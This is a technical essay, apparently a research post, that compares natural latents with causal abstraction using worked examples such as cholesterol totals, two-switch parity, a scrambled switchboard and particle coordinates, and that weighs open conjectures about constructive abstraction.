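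Choosing among them requires some idea of what they are for. A regional forecaster and a farmer in the first valley, for example, would need different latents from the same four stations. In *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, Daniel C suggests a way to approach such questions. He works on ontology identification, roughly the problem of finding the concepts a system uses to model the world. He argues that many problems in the theory of agents and in AI alignment depend on it, and that working back from those problems can show what properties a solution needs.

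We can also build a hierarchy by adding the latents already found to the set of variables. The natural latent over the stations in the first valley is the pair (R, A), and over those in the second valley it is (R, B). If we treat these two latents as new parts, R is an exact natural latent over them. This second search succeeds because each valley bit now appears in only one part, whereas a search over all four stations would have failed.

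Hierarchies do not fit easily into constructive abstraction, which allows each low-level variable to contribute to only one high-level variable. If each station's record is a single low-level variable, the same record has to supply both R and a valley bit. Splitting the record into separate bits solves the problem here, but in a neural network the bits might be spread over many neurons. Separating them would then require a translation, which brings back the freedom that Sutter and colleagues found.

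### Selection by known invariances

Causal abstraction researchers have also proposed ways to narrow the choice of map, one of which starts from transformations known to make no difference. Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, assume that the clusters of variables are given and ask which values of each cluster to merge. Without further information about the mechanisms, merging nothing is the only choice certain to satisfy the abstract invariance condition.

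They explain this with three pictures, the second of which is the first rotated. Merging these two is harmless if the label to predict is "cat" or "dog", but not if it records whether the animal is lying on its side, because the two pictures then need different labels. One cannot tell from the pictures alone which kind of label is to be predicted.

Suppose the modeller knows that rotation never affects the label. Kroeger and colleagues call a transformation a structural invariance if applying it to a cluster's value leaves every variable the cluster directly affects unchanged, for every setting of the noise and the other causes. They link two values whenever a known invariance turns one into the other, then merge each connected group of values. They prove that the resulting map always satisfies the abstract invariance condition, and that no coarser map is guaranteed to satisfy it given the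 same information. A modeller who knows only some of the invariances gets a finer map than necessary, but it still satisfies the condition.

Both methods can therefore work by finding connected groups in a graph. The redundancy graph joins values of different clusters that occur together, whereas the invariance graph joins values of the same cluster that have the same effects. In the original three-cluster example, flipping a noise bit is an invariance, so the first two clusters keep only their signals, as they do under redundancy. The last cluster affects nothing, so it keeps neither bit if the modeller uses every invariance. The combined procedure keeps the last cluster's signal, because every cluster's variable must recover the latent.

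Invariance also doesn't depend on how strong an effect is. If copying has a 10% error rate, flipping a noise bit still doesn't affect the next cluster, so the method still selects the signal, but redundancy across the clusters fails.

In an election example from Kroeger and colleagues, redundancy selects a simpler variable than invariance alone does. Three districts each vote for candidate A or B, and the majority wins. The order of the votes doesn't matter, and this invariance reduces the eight possible voting patterns to four vote totals. If the two parts are the full set of votes and the result, the exact natural latent is the winner, which has only two values and also satisfies the invariance condition. But the latent depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are the three districts and they vote independently, they share no information, so the natural latent is a constant and carries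 no information about the winner.

In practice, Kroeger and colleagues find the groups with contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to give similar representations to transformed versions of the same example and different representations to different examples. They tested this on a simulated election with two provinces, where a candidate's popularity affected the votes in both. The task was to estimate the effect of giving candidate A every vote in one province. When trained to be invariant to the order of votes, the network had a clearly lower error than an earlier method designed to keep all the information. The earlier method had trouble beating an estimate that treated correlation as causation.

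They also estimated treatment effects for pneumonia using about 6,000 small chest X-ray images, and again their errors were lower for every representation size they tried. They assumed that shifting, zooming, cropping, flipping, jittering or blurring an image makes no difference. These assumptions are common in image classification, but cropping or blurring an X-ray could remove signs of disease. The guarantee holds only if the invariances are true, which the method assumes.

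### Selection by available interventions

The interventions people can carry out also limit which variables they can distinguish. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) considers observed data that are an unknown invertible function of hidden variables with an unknown causal graph. Researchers have pairs of observations from before and after a random intervention, but they do not know which hidden variables it changed.

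Earlier work had shown that such pairs can reveal the full causal graph if each hidden variable is sometimes the only target of an intervention. Such precise interventions are impossible in many systems, so Li and colleagues allow interventions on arbitrary groups of variables and ask how much of the causal model the data still determine. They find that the data determine an abstraction of the model, and they give a graphical criterion for how coarse it is, based on which groups the interventions can target. The available interventions therefore determine the level of detail, so the modeller doesn't have to choose it.

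The approach has strict data requirements. The two observations in a pair must come from the same case, so that the noise stays the same wherever the intervention has not replaced it. A clinical trial doesn't provide such pairs, since nobody sees how the same patient would have done without the treatment. Li and colleagues suggest that the approach better suits records of systems that change over time, where a random intervention may happen at any step. Each intervention must also completely cut its targets off from their usual causes.

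The three-cluster example illustrates the idea, although it is much simpler than the systems in their paper. Suppose the only available intervention replaces both bits of the first cluster. In the pairs, the signals in the second and third clusters sometimes change, but the noise bits there never do, so the pairs separate signal from noise in those two clusters. But they give no reason to discard the noise, because an invertible function of the hidden variables preserves all of them. Redundancy justifies discarding the noise because the noise in one cluster can't be inferred from another.

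## Why redundancy in observations does not secure causal consistency

In the three-cluster example, redundancy and causal consistency select the same variable because the signal the clusters share is also the only thing each cluster passes to the next. This need not be true in other systems. The natural latent conditions use only the observed distribution, so they select the same variable for every causal model that produces that distribution, even if the variable is causally consistent in one model and not in another.

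### Two bits that always agree

Suppose two fair bits, X₁ and X₂, always have the same value. The shared value is an exact natural latent, since either bit reveals it and the bits have nothing else in common. At least three causal models fit the observations.

| | X₁ causes X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ | A hidden bit C causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | X₁ = N, X₂ = X₁ | X₂ = N, X₁ = X₂ | X₁ = C, X₂ = C |
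| Chance that both are 1, without intervention | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of X₂ = 1 after do(X₁ = 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of X₁ = 1 after do(X₂ = 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The hidden coin and the noisy copying device raised the same difficulty, but weak correlation could have explained it. In this case, the models disagree about interventions even though the natural latent has no error.

The example also shows a limit on what translation between agents can achieve, because two agents can have the same concept and disagree about how to act on it. Suppose Alice thinks X₁ causes X₂, while Bob thinks a hidden bit causes both. They make the same predictions about what they will see, which Wentworth and Lorell call agreement on observables, and their latents match perfectly. But if Alice proposes to set X₂ to 1 by setting X₁ to 1, Bob expects the plan to fail half the time.

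Xia and Bareinboim give a general result of this kind, the abstract causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns three layers of distributions: observational, interventional, and counterfactual. Informally, a high-level model that matches the low-level model on a lower layer will almost never also match it on a higher one. The theorem holds for any constructive abstraction map τ and extends an earlier theorem about models that share the same variables.

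Their cancer drug example shows that the mismatch can come from a high-level model's equations even when its variables are well chosen. One high-level model fits the observations but overestimates the effect of giving everyone both doses. Xia and Bareinboim also construct a high-level model that predicts this effect correctly. It has the same two variables, complete treatment and recovery, and the same observational distribution. It differs in that treatment and recovery share a noise term, which represents the patient's wealth.

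The theorem's "almost never" allows exceptions, and systems with exact natural latents are themselves exceptional. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out that natural latents avoid the problem, but the example of the two equal bits does.

Xia and Bareinboim conclude that modellers need causal assumptions and suggest a causal diagram over the clusters. The diagram has an arrow from one cluster to another if any variable in the first directly affects any variable in the second, and a dashed double arrow if the clusters share hidden causes. It contains much less information than a full low-level model, but it is enough for the equal bits. If the diagram has an arrow from X₁ to X₂ and no double arrow, then setting X₁ to 1 must make X₂ equal to 1. But someone has to supply the diagram, because mediation and redundancy hold whichever way the arrow points.

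### A natural latent without a definite effect

In the equal-bits example, redundancy leads to usable variables, because a high-level model that keeps both bits is causally consistent once the modeller knows the arrows. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, no choice of arrows makes the high-level model causally consistent.

Suppose half the people in a population have LDL and HDL levels both at 0, and the other half have both at 1. A disease occurs exactly when LDL exceeds HDL, so nobody in the population has it. Diets can produce other levels.

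| LDL | HDL | Total | Difference (LDL − HDL) | Disease | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | half |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | no | half |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes | none |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | no | none |

The total is an exact natural latent over LDL and HDL because it can be inferred from either level, and given the total, neither level varies. Yet setting the total to 2 has no definite effect. A diet that sets both levels to 1 leaves people healthy, while a diet that sets LDL to 2 and HDL to 0 makes them all ill.

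Redundancy favors the sum of the two levels here, while causal consistency favors the difference. The difference is always 0 in the population, so it explains none of the dependence between the levels, but the disease depends on it. Xia and Bareinboim make a similar point with a model in which each level is either 0 or 1. In their model, the chance of disease is 90% with LDL alone and 10% with HDL alone, although the sum is 1 in both cases. The sum violates the abstract invariance condition, and the difference satisfies it.

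No amount of data from this population would reveal the problem. If the disease instead occurred when the total exceeded 2, everyone would still be healthy, and the total would be a consistent variable. Even with the correct causal diagram, which has arrows from LDL and HDL to the disease, we could not distinguish the two mechanisms, because nobody has the levels at which they differ.

The example also shows a limit of the uniqueness theorem for natural latents. LDL + HDL, 2 × LDL and 2 × HDL are equal for everyone in the population, so they count as the same natural latent. But if an experimenter set someone's LDL to 2 and HDL to 0, they would be 2, 4 and 0. The theorem identifies natural latents only on states that occur in the population, whereas a causal abstraction needs a map τ that covers every state an experimenter can create.

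The problem remains even if the data contain a few exceptions. Suppose one person in 1,000 has an LDL of 2 and an HDL of 0, and the rest divide evenly between the two usual states. The total is still a good approximate natural latent, with a mediation error of about 0.010 bits and redundancy errors of 0 and 0.010. Only 0.2% of people with a total of 2 are ill, but the diet that produces an LDL of 2 and an HDL of 0 makes everyone ill. The errors weight each state by its frequency in the data, and an intervention can make a rare state common.

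### Setting a value that has many copies

Exact redundancy requires the parts to agree, as LDL and HDL do in the population, but an intervention on one part can break this agreement. So it is unclear what do(Λ = 1) should mean when every part contains its own copy of Λ.

Copies that agree in observations can disagree after an intervention on one of them. If X₁ and X₂ both copy a hidden fair bit, setting X₁ to 1 makes them differ half the time, and no single value of Λ can then be read from both. If X₁ causes X₂, setting X₁ changes both, but setting X₂ can still make them differ. In a gas, heating one chunk makes it hotter than the others, and the chunks return to a common temperature only after the energy has spread.

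Changing all the copies at once avoids the disagreement but may be impossible. Suppose the two parts are the first 500 and last 500 rolls of a die of unknown bias. Filing the die after the 500th roll changes the bias for the second part only, since the earlier rolls have already happened. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, raise a related doubt about the ideal gas law. They are not sure that it is meaningful to change the temperature while keeping pressure and volume constant. In their framework, as in Beckers and Halpern's, the list of allowed interventions can exclude cases like this.

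Even if someone can change every copy, doing so may not have the same effect as changing what the copies have in common. Suppose two barometers always agree, so their shared reading is a natural latent. Someone could turn both needles to "low" by hand, or the air pressure could fall. Both barometers would read "low" in either case, but only the fall in pressure would affect the weather. The natural latent conditions do not determine whether Λ refers to the readings or to the pressure that causes them.

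A modeller might instead merge the copies into one high-level variable, Λ. In a chain S₁ → S₂ → S₃ where each signal copies the one before, this removes both arrows, because Xia and Bareinboim's cluster diagram keeps only arrows between clusters. The more widely a causal network repeats a variable, the more of the network this merging removes. Suppose an alarm also copies S₂. The merged model is then Λ → alarm, and it correctly predicts what happens if someone sets all three signals to the same value. But it cannot represent setting S₁ alone, which changes the alarm, or setting S₃ alone, which doesn't. An engineer who wants to know where to cut the wire needs the model with three separate signals.

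### Which actions count as interventions

To ask whether setting a latent has a consistent effect, we must first decide which actions count as setting it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* provides a framework for this decision. It separates actions in the world from interventions in a model, and defines an interpretation as a rule that matches the two. The model's variables correspond to functions of low-level measurements, as the total does in the cholesterol example.

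The paper opens with a dialogue between two researchers. Sofia believes A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts an action as the right intervention only if the result matches her prediction, so no experiment could prove her wrong.

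It is hard to avoid Sofia's rule, because four requirements that each sound reasonable lead to it:

- If an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller includes.
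- An action that creates dependencies the causal graph excludes doesn't count as any intervention.

The paper proves that, for any action that changes the distribution, an interpretation meeting all four requirements agrees with Sofia's rule. Under that rule, every model that fits the observations also passes every interventional test. A supporter of natural latents could therefore use the rule to defend any latent, for example by saying that diets with the wrong outcome were not really interventions on total cholesterol.

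Dropping the first requirement makes it possible to refute a model. One alternative interpretation counts only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. The paper applies this interpretation to an example in which LDL and HDL are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. In observational data, the average score rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of total cholesterol. An action that raises average LDL by 1 should therefore raise the average score by 0.5, but the score rises by 2. Raising average HDL by 1 instead lowers the score by 1. An experimenter can refute the model based on total cholesterol by measuring only the total and the disease score, without knowing that there are two kinds of cholesterol.

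Another interpretation accepts only the simplest action that achieves an intervention, but its result depends on how simplicity is measured. In the paper's example, a person can move to positions 1 to 3 on the left or 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1, and even positions give −1. A high-level model that records only the side predicts a reward of +1 with probability 2/3 after "go left". If the simplest action is the least specific one, the person picks a position on the left at random, and the prediction is correct. If the simplest action is the shortest walk, the person always goes to position 2 and gets −1. The measure of simplicity has to come from outside the causal model, or the interpretation becomes circular again.

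One of the researchers behind this framework commented on *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* that their preprint certainly does not answer the question. The researcher called the problem a main reason to doubt that this kind of causal model will be a good mathematical framework for agency. A reply points out that every theory of counterfactual statements has the same problem. "If X were the case" covers many possible worlds, and nobody has a principled way to weight them.

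### Requiring the conditions under every intervention

A natural repair is to require mediation and redundancy in the undisturbed system and after every allowed intervention. The functions that recover Λ from each part must stay the same throughout, or the requirement is too easy to meet. For instance, if a hidden bit causes the bits X₁ and X₂, then X₁ and X₂ become independent after do(X₁ = 1), and a constant would then count as their natural latent.

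With fixed functions, total cholesterol fails the stricter requirement if the list includes the diet with an LDL of 2 and an HDL of 0. In the population, the total equals both 2 × LDL and 2 × HDL, but after this diet the formulas give 4 and 0.

The requirement is too strict in one respect. If X₁ causes X₂, the requirement excludes the intervention do(X₂ = 0), because the copies then differ half the time. A high-level model that keeps both bits can handle this intervention.

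The natural latent condition is also too weak to guarantee causal consistency. Suppose two machines store the same bit S. The first machine also has a switch, and a lamp that is on exactly when the switch is on. The allowed interventions set S to the same value in both machines and put the switch in either position. S is an exact natural latent over the machines after each of these interventions. But "set S to 1" doesn't determine whether the lamp is on, so a high-level model containing only S and the lamp is inconsistent.

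Mediation and redundancy describe one distribution at a time, so they cannot show whether two interventions that set Λ to the same value have the same effects. The missing condition is that everything else in the high-level model has the same distribution after every allowed intervention that sets Λ to a given value. Wentworth's 2020 criterion already included a similar condition. Assuming this condition would make a joint theorem almost trivial, because it is very close to the definition of causal consistency. A useful theorem would have to derive the condition from something easier to check, such as experiments with a few of the interventions.

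### When the parts are a cause and its effects

In one case, natural latents do lead to causal consistency. A short derivation illustrates this, but it is not a published theorem. Let X be a cluster of variables, D the variables it affects, and Λ = f(X) a natural latent over the two parts X and D. Suppose X and D have no hidden common cause.

1. Without a hidden common cause, P(D | do(X = x)) = P(D | X = x) for every x that occurs.
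2. By mediation, P(D | X = x) = P(D | Λ = f(x)).
3. Therefore, two interventions on X that give Λ the same value have the same effect on D.

The effects agree in their probabilities, but the formal invariance condition requires them to agree for each setting of the noise, and they may not. The derivation fails for the latent over LDL and HDL because these are two causes of the disease, not a cause and its effect. It also covers only states that already occur, so it would not apply to the unusual diet.

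Wentworth and Lorell describe a type of system that fits. The system evolves step by step, and over some long period it conserves one component of its state and loses the information in the rest. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the later one. If the initial state includes everything that affects the later one, apart from fresh noise, the two states have no hidden common cause. Setting the conserved component at the start then has a nearly definite effect. A closed box of gas is an example.

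The approximate case shows how observational errors relate to causal ones. Compare the effect of a particular state x with the effect that Λ alone predicts, using the KL divergence. If each x has its usual frequency, the average divergence is

Σ P(x) × KL( P(D | do(x)) ‖ P(D | Λ = f(x)) ) = I(X; D | Λ),

which is exactly the mediation error. If experimenters make some states more common than usual, but none by more than a factor of K, the average divergence is at most K times the mediation error.

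This bound can become useless. In the population where one person in 1,000 has an LDL of 2 and an HDL of 0, X is the pair of levels, D is the disease, Λ is the total, and the mediation error is about 0.010 bits. A diet that gives everyone those levels makes them 1,000 times as common, so the bound rises to about 10 bits. The actual divergence is about 9 bits, because the disease is certain after the diet, but the chance predicted from the total alone is 0.2%.

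### Weighting interventions by how likely they are

Beckers and colleagues developed approximate causal abstraction because high-level models in science are rarely exact. In one of their examples, climate researchers had learned high-level variables from maps of wind and sea surface temperature over the Pacific. One state of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño, a periodic warming of the ocean, but the model's predictions were only approximately right.

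Beckers and colleagues measure such errors with a distance between high-level states, which the modeller chooses to suit the application. They compare the results of the two routes from a low-level intervention to a high-level state, and take the largest distance between them over all noise settings and allowed interventions. If this distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. When α is zero, this is the exact τ-abstraction of Beckers and Halpern.

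The worst case is often too pessimistic. Someone could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody does this, and a heater with a fan spreads the heat fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an intervention distribution, Pr(i | j), which is the probability that people carry out the high-level intervention j by means of the low-level intervention i. The error of j is then

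Σᵢ Pr(i | j) × (average distance between the two routes for i),

where the average is over the noise. The error of the model is the largest error of any high-level intervention j. In both versions, Beckers and colleagues match low-level noise to high-level noise in whatever way makes the error smallest.

Suppose that, in the original cholesterol population, the high-level model predicts no disease after do(total = 2), and a wrong prediction about the disease counts as a distance of 1. The worst-case error is then 1. If 99% of diets that set the total to 2 set both LDL and HDL to 1, and the other 1% set LDL to 2 and HDL to 0, the expected error is 0.01. If half of all patients adopt the second diet, the expected error rises to 0.5, even though the disease mechanism and the original population data are the same.

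A joint theory would need a proof that small mediation and redundancy errors imply a small expected distance for a stated intervention distribution. The bound with the factor K is a simple result of this kind, but it assumes that the parts are a cause and its effects, that there is no hidden common cause, and that interventions stay close to the usual frequencies. The proof would also have to convert errors measured in bits into the modeller's chosen distance. Beckers and colleagues met a similar problem when they combined a low-level approximation with an exact abstraction. An error of α at the low level can become kα at the high level, where k depends on how τ stretches distances.

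### Reading a high-level intervention as a mixture

Projected abstractions, from *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, define a high-level intervention as a random mixture of low-level values, weighted by their usual probabilities given the variable's causes. With this definition, the paper's algorithm turns any fully specified low-level model and any constructive map τ into a high-level model that gives correct answers to all high-level queries, including counterfactual ones.

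This makes the causal graph more complicated. In the paper's insurance example, two companies sell the same two cheap plans, one of which pays 90% of claims and the other 10%. Among customers with a cheap plan, 80% of those at the first company have the better one, compared with 20% at the second. The chance of approval after "choose a cheap plan" is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The high-level model needs an additional arrow from company to approval because "cheap" doesn't specify which of the two plans a customer has. If a variable that omits such detail affects two outcomes, the graph also needs a hidden common cause of both.

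A mediation test can help here because it shows that "cheap" does not explain the dependence between company and approval. A summary that mediated between the plan's causes and effects would not need the additional arrow. But the test detects a lost detail only if that detail varies with something else in the data. If each company sold the two cheap plans equally often, approval among customers with a cheap plan would be 50% at both companies. "Cheap" would then pass the test even though the two plans would differ as much as before.

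The choice of mixture is also a convention. The paper acknowledges that many choices are possible and recommends usual frequencies as a generally useful one. In the original cholesterol population, everyone with a total of 2 has both levels at 1, so "set the total to 2" would mean "set both levels to 1". The projected model would correctly predict no disease in this case, but it would not reveal the risk of the diet with an LDL of 2 and an HDL of 0.

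A joint theory based on mixtures would therefore have to prove that the proportions stay the same when people begin to act on the latent, or describe how they change. The insurance example gives a reason to expect change, because customers who learn that one cheap plan pays nine times as often as the other will not keep choosing between them in the same proportions.

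## Dependence on the choice of low-level variables

Natural latents and causal abstraction both start from a list of low-level variables. Natural latents are defined by mediation and redundancy, which are conditions on the parts of a system, so someone has to choose the parts first. Causal abstraction requires a causal model with variables that an experimenter can set. Neither theory provides a way to choose the low-level variables, and two lists that describe a system equally well can lead to different high-level variables.

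### Two particles on a line

Chan and colleagues point out that every attempt to define natural abstractions, including resampling and the Telephone Theorem, depends on a list of low-level variables. Their example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of zero. The two positions share information, since either one reveals the side. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and separation, and the separation doesn't reveal the side.

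As an illustration with numbers, suppose the positions X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of ρ = 0.9. Their mutual information is

I(X₁; X₂) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) ≈ 1.2 bits.

If the particles have equal mass, the centre of mass is C = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and the separation is D = X₁ − X₂. The covariance of C and D is half the difference between the variances of X₁ and X₂, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so C and D share no information. The pair (C, D) still contains the same information as (X₁, X₂), but its natural latent is a constant.

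C and D are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. Rotating the original axes by only 22.5 degrees gives two variables that share 0.82 bits, so there is no sharp boundary between descriptions with redundancy and those without it.

In Chan and colleagues' example, a little dependence can remain after the change of variables. Suppose both particles are on the same side of zero, with each side equally probable, and each particle is equally likely to be anywhere within one unit of zero on that side. The positions then share exactly 1 bit, which is the side. The centre of mass and the separation share 0.44 bits, but this information is no longer the side. They are dependent because particles whose centre is near the edge of their range must be close together. Cruder changes also have large effects. Adding a copy of a variable creates redundancy, and merging two variables hides whatever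 they had in common.

Wentworth replied that the local causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He thinks variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space don't make sense, partly because an agent doesn't normally observe such mixtures. People can still describe the inside of each patch in different ways, but he considers this harmless. He is right for natural latents, since replacing X₁ with a one-to-one function of X₁ alone doesn't change any of the errors in the conditions.

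If the particles are far apart, locality favours the positions over C and D. One critic was not convinced that locality settles the matter in general. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it seems reasonable, yet it isn't local. Many changes of variables, each involving a few neighbours, can also add up to a change that involves the whole system. And locality doesn't determine the size of the patches, although single sensors and groups of nine have very different natural latents.

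In another discussion, a reader objected that people can find the cluster of dogs among animals only if they already know which properties to compare, such as fur, barking or genomes. Wentworth agreed that the choice of axes is a separate degree of freedom that a theory has to handle. He expects robustness to resolve most of this problem, because many different choices of axes lead to the same clusters. This is plausible for dogs, which differ from cats in thousands of correlated ways, but it fails for the two particles, which have only two axes.

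### Particles and fluids

Causal abstraction also depends on the choice of low-level variables. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are constructive, which would mean that the low-level variables in any strong abstraction already fall into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable. Wentworth (2020) argued in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* that the conjecture is probably wrong, because a good high-level model may require a different set of low-level variables.

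Wentworth's example was a large number of particles that collide like billiard balls, with a fluid as the high-level model. The Lagrangian low-level description records the position and momentum of each particle, and the Eulerian one records the density of mass and momentum at each place. He treats the two as equivalent, but their causal graphs differ. Any particle might collide with any other, since nobody knows in advance which ones will meet, whereas each place interacts only with neighbouring places. A fluid model can give each region of space its own cluster of places, but not its own cluster of particles, because particles move between regions.

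A researcher working with Frederick Eberhardt, who co-wrote *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, then asked Wentworth to write up the counterexample. The researcher had also thought the conjecture obviously false, but every counterexample they had tried to build either contained a causal cycle or was not a strong abstraction. Wentworth's example also failed, because the fluid model is not a τ-abstraction of the particles. He withdrew it and concluded that τ-abstraction applies more narrowly than he had thought.

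One obstacle is that no intervention on particles corresponds to setting the density of a single region. To set the density in one region, an experimenter has to keep all the other particles out of it. An intervention can do this only by giving those particles definite positions elsewhere, which sets the density in other regions as well.

### A model with scrambled variables

Wentworth then proposed another counterexample. Its low-level model starts with any structural causal model over variables X₁, …, Xₙ. A random permutation σ scrambles these variables, and each Yᵢ is computed from whichever X lands in position i. The high-level model has the same X variables and Z, an unscrambled version of the Y variables.

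A version with two sensors illustrates how this works. The readings X₁ and X₂ are independent bits. A switchboard S connects the sensors to two displays, Y₁ and Y₂. If S is straight, Y₁ shows X₁ and Y₂ shows X₂. If S is crossed, Y₁ shows X₂ and Y₂ shows X₁. The high-level model ignores the wiring and has one variable for each sensor's display:

- Z₁ is the value on the display connected to the first sensor, so Z₁ = X₁.
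- Z₂ is the value on the display connected to the second sensor, so Z₂ = X₂.

The abstraction map τ keeps X₁ and X₂. It uses S to match each display to its sensor, then copies the displays into Z₁ and Z₂ accordingly.

| Low-level intervention | High-level counterpart | Effect on Z₁ and Z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set X₁ to 1 | do(X₁ = 1) | Z₁ becomes 1 |
| Set S to crossed | do nothing | none, although the displays may swap values |
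| Set S to straight and Y₁ to 1 | do(Z₁ = 1) | Z₁ becomes 1, Z₂ still follows X₂ |
| Set S to crossed and Y₂ to 1 | do(Z₁ = 1) | the same |
| Set only Y₁ to 1 | none | depends on S |

Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, and the two models agree for all noise values, so this is a strong abstraction. But Z₁ and Z₂ both depend on S, Y₁ and Y₂, so they have no separate clusters, and the abstraction is not constructive.

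If each display added its own random error, turning the switch would change which error affects Z₁. If these errors were independent and had the same distribution, the probabilities would still match, but the models would no longer agree case by case, and a τ-abstraction requires that they do. The two-sensor version avoids this problem because its displays have no errors.

Wentworth was fairly sure that his model met the definition of a strong abstraction. However, a constructive abstraction needs only some suitable map, and he had not ruled out a different τ, though he doubted there was one. In the two-sensor version, no other map works. The high-level model contains two separate cause-and-effect pairs, and each pair needs its own display because the displays are the only low-level variables that anything else affects. But the switch determines which sensor a display follows, and it can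 belong to only one cluster. This check is an illustration rather than a published proof.

Wentworth also suggested weakening the definition to let the clusters depend on the values of the low-level variables. That would cover the switchboard, since each sensor has its own display once the switch's position is known. He knew of no counterexample to the weakened conjecture.

Scrambling also hides redundancy. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, Y₁ equals X₁ 75% of the time, and their mutual information is only 0.19 bits. After unscrambling, Z₁ always equals X₁, and their common value is an exact natural latent.

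### The state of the conjecture

Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024) prove a special case of the conjecture in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*. They show that every strong abstraction is constructive if both models and the map τ are linear, assuming that there are no hidden common causes and that causal effects don't cancel out.

In the linear case, when two high-level variables share a low-level variable, setting one can leave the other undetermined. Suppose A, B and C are independent low-level variables, and the high-level variables are A + B and B + C. An experimenter can set A + B to 1 with A = 1 and B = 0, or with A = 0 and B = 1. If C is 0, then B + C is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the high-level model can't predict it. This theorem doesn't apply to the switchboard because reading the displays according to the position of a switch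 is not a linear operation.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, claim to have strong abstractions that are not constructive. They consider concepts that correspond to slanted directions in the space of two variables, A and B, and count setting one concept as an intervention. In Beckers and Halpern's definition, an intervention must set A, B or both to fixed values. Setting one variable leaves both concepts undetermined, and setting both variables fixes both concepts. Setting one concept alone therefore has no low-level counterpart, so the example is not a strong abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense. The same is true when the concepts are the centre of mass and separation of two particles and the low-level variables are the particles' positions.

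Other recent work treats constructive abstraction as the standard case without resolving the conjecture. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion and shows that it implies strong abstraction, which is the easy direction. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes it as the most common type and the only one that can meet the paper's conditions for a realistic model.

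The general conjecture appears to have no published proof or refutation. Beckers and Halpern allowed for unspecified minor technical conditions, which could still exclude models like the switchboard. But a condition that forbids one variable from determining which others belong together would not be minor, since this happens whenever particles move through space.

### Information that no part holds alone

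Some causal variables contain information that no single part of the system reveals. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and another at the top. The lamp is on exactly when the switches are in different positions, so flipping either one changes it. Suppose the positions B (bottom) and T (top) are independent fair bits. Their parity, P, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

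Parity is a good high-level variable for this system. Flipping both switches at once leaves P and the lamp unchanged, so P satisfies the abstract invariance condition, and the high-level model P → lamp is consistent. But neither switch alone provides any information about P. Researchers use the term synergy for information that variables provide only together.

Parity is a very poor latent over the two switches. Seeing one switch leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about P, so each redundancy error is 1 bit. The mediation error is also 1 bit, because anyone who knows P can work out one switch from the other. The switches are independent, so the natural latent over them is a constant.

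The result changes if the two switches form one part and the lamp forms the other. Either part alone determines P, and nothing else connects the two parts, so P is an exact natural latent. Other ways of dividing the same three variables give different results.

| Parts | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|
| Bottom switch / top switch | a constant |
| Both switches / lamp | the parity |
| Bottom switch / top switch and lamp | the bottom switch |
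| Top switch / bottom switch and lamp | the top switch |
| Bottom switch / top switch / lamp | none |

There is no exact natural latent over all three parts because any two of them are independent. A latent recoverable from each part would have to be constant, and a constant doesn't explain why any two parts determine the third.

Partial information decomposition is a well-known attempt to divide what two sources reveal about a target into redundant information, information unique to each source, and synergistic information. For the switches and the lamp, the whole bit is synergistic. Chan and colleagues report that researchers listed properties a measure of redundancy should have and proved that no measure can have them all. Wentworth told them that he doesn't find the decomposition useful for his purposes, because it deals with small systems, where he doesn't expect any definition of redundancy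 to behave as he wants.

Large systems have synergy too. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work pointed out that a single atom is not enough to tell whether it belongs to a dog or an elephant. Bigger chunks help with animals, since a piece of DNA identifies the species, but may not help with a precisely engineered nanomachine whose parts each look the same in several states. Wentworth agreed that ordinary concepts need a weaker condition than redundancy in every part. He considered requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to identify the latent, and hoped the atoms would then be nearly independent given the latent.

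But he also saw that information can be spread out so that any 2% of the variables reveal it, while any smaller set reveals nothing. He thought this requires enormous variables, so limiting their size might rule it out. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method from cryptography, shows that such a limit wouldn't be enough. It hides a number between 0 and 1,008 as the constant term of a random polynomial of degree 19 modulo 1,009, and gives each of 1,000 parts the polynomial's value at a different point. Any 20 values determine the polynomial and so the secret, while 19 reveal nothing about it. Each part holds only about 10 bits. The parts are also far from independent given the secret, because any 20 of them determine all the others.

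### Ways out of the circle

The staircase example shows a circularity in the plan to select high-level variables by redundancy. Redundancy identifies the parity only after someone has put the switches in one part and the lamp in the other. But a constructive map consists of clusters and a function on each one, so grouping the switches is already a large part of choosing the abstraction. Redundancy can help to choose the functions only after the clusters have been chosen.

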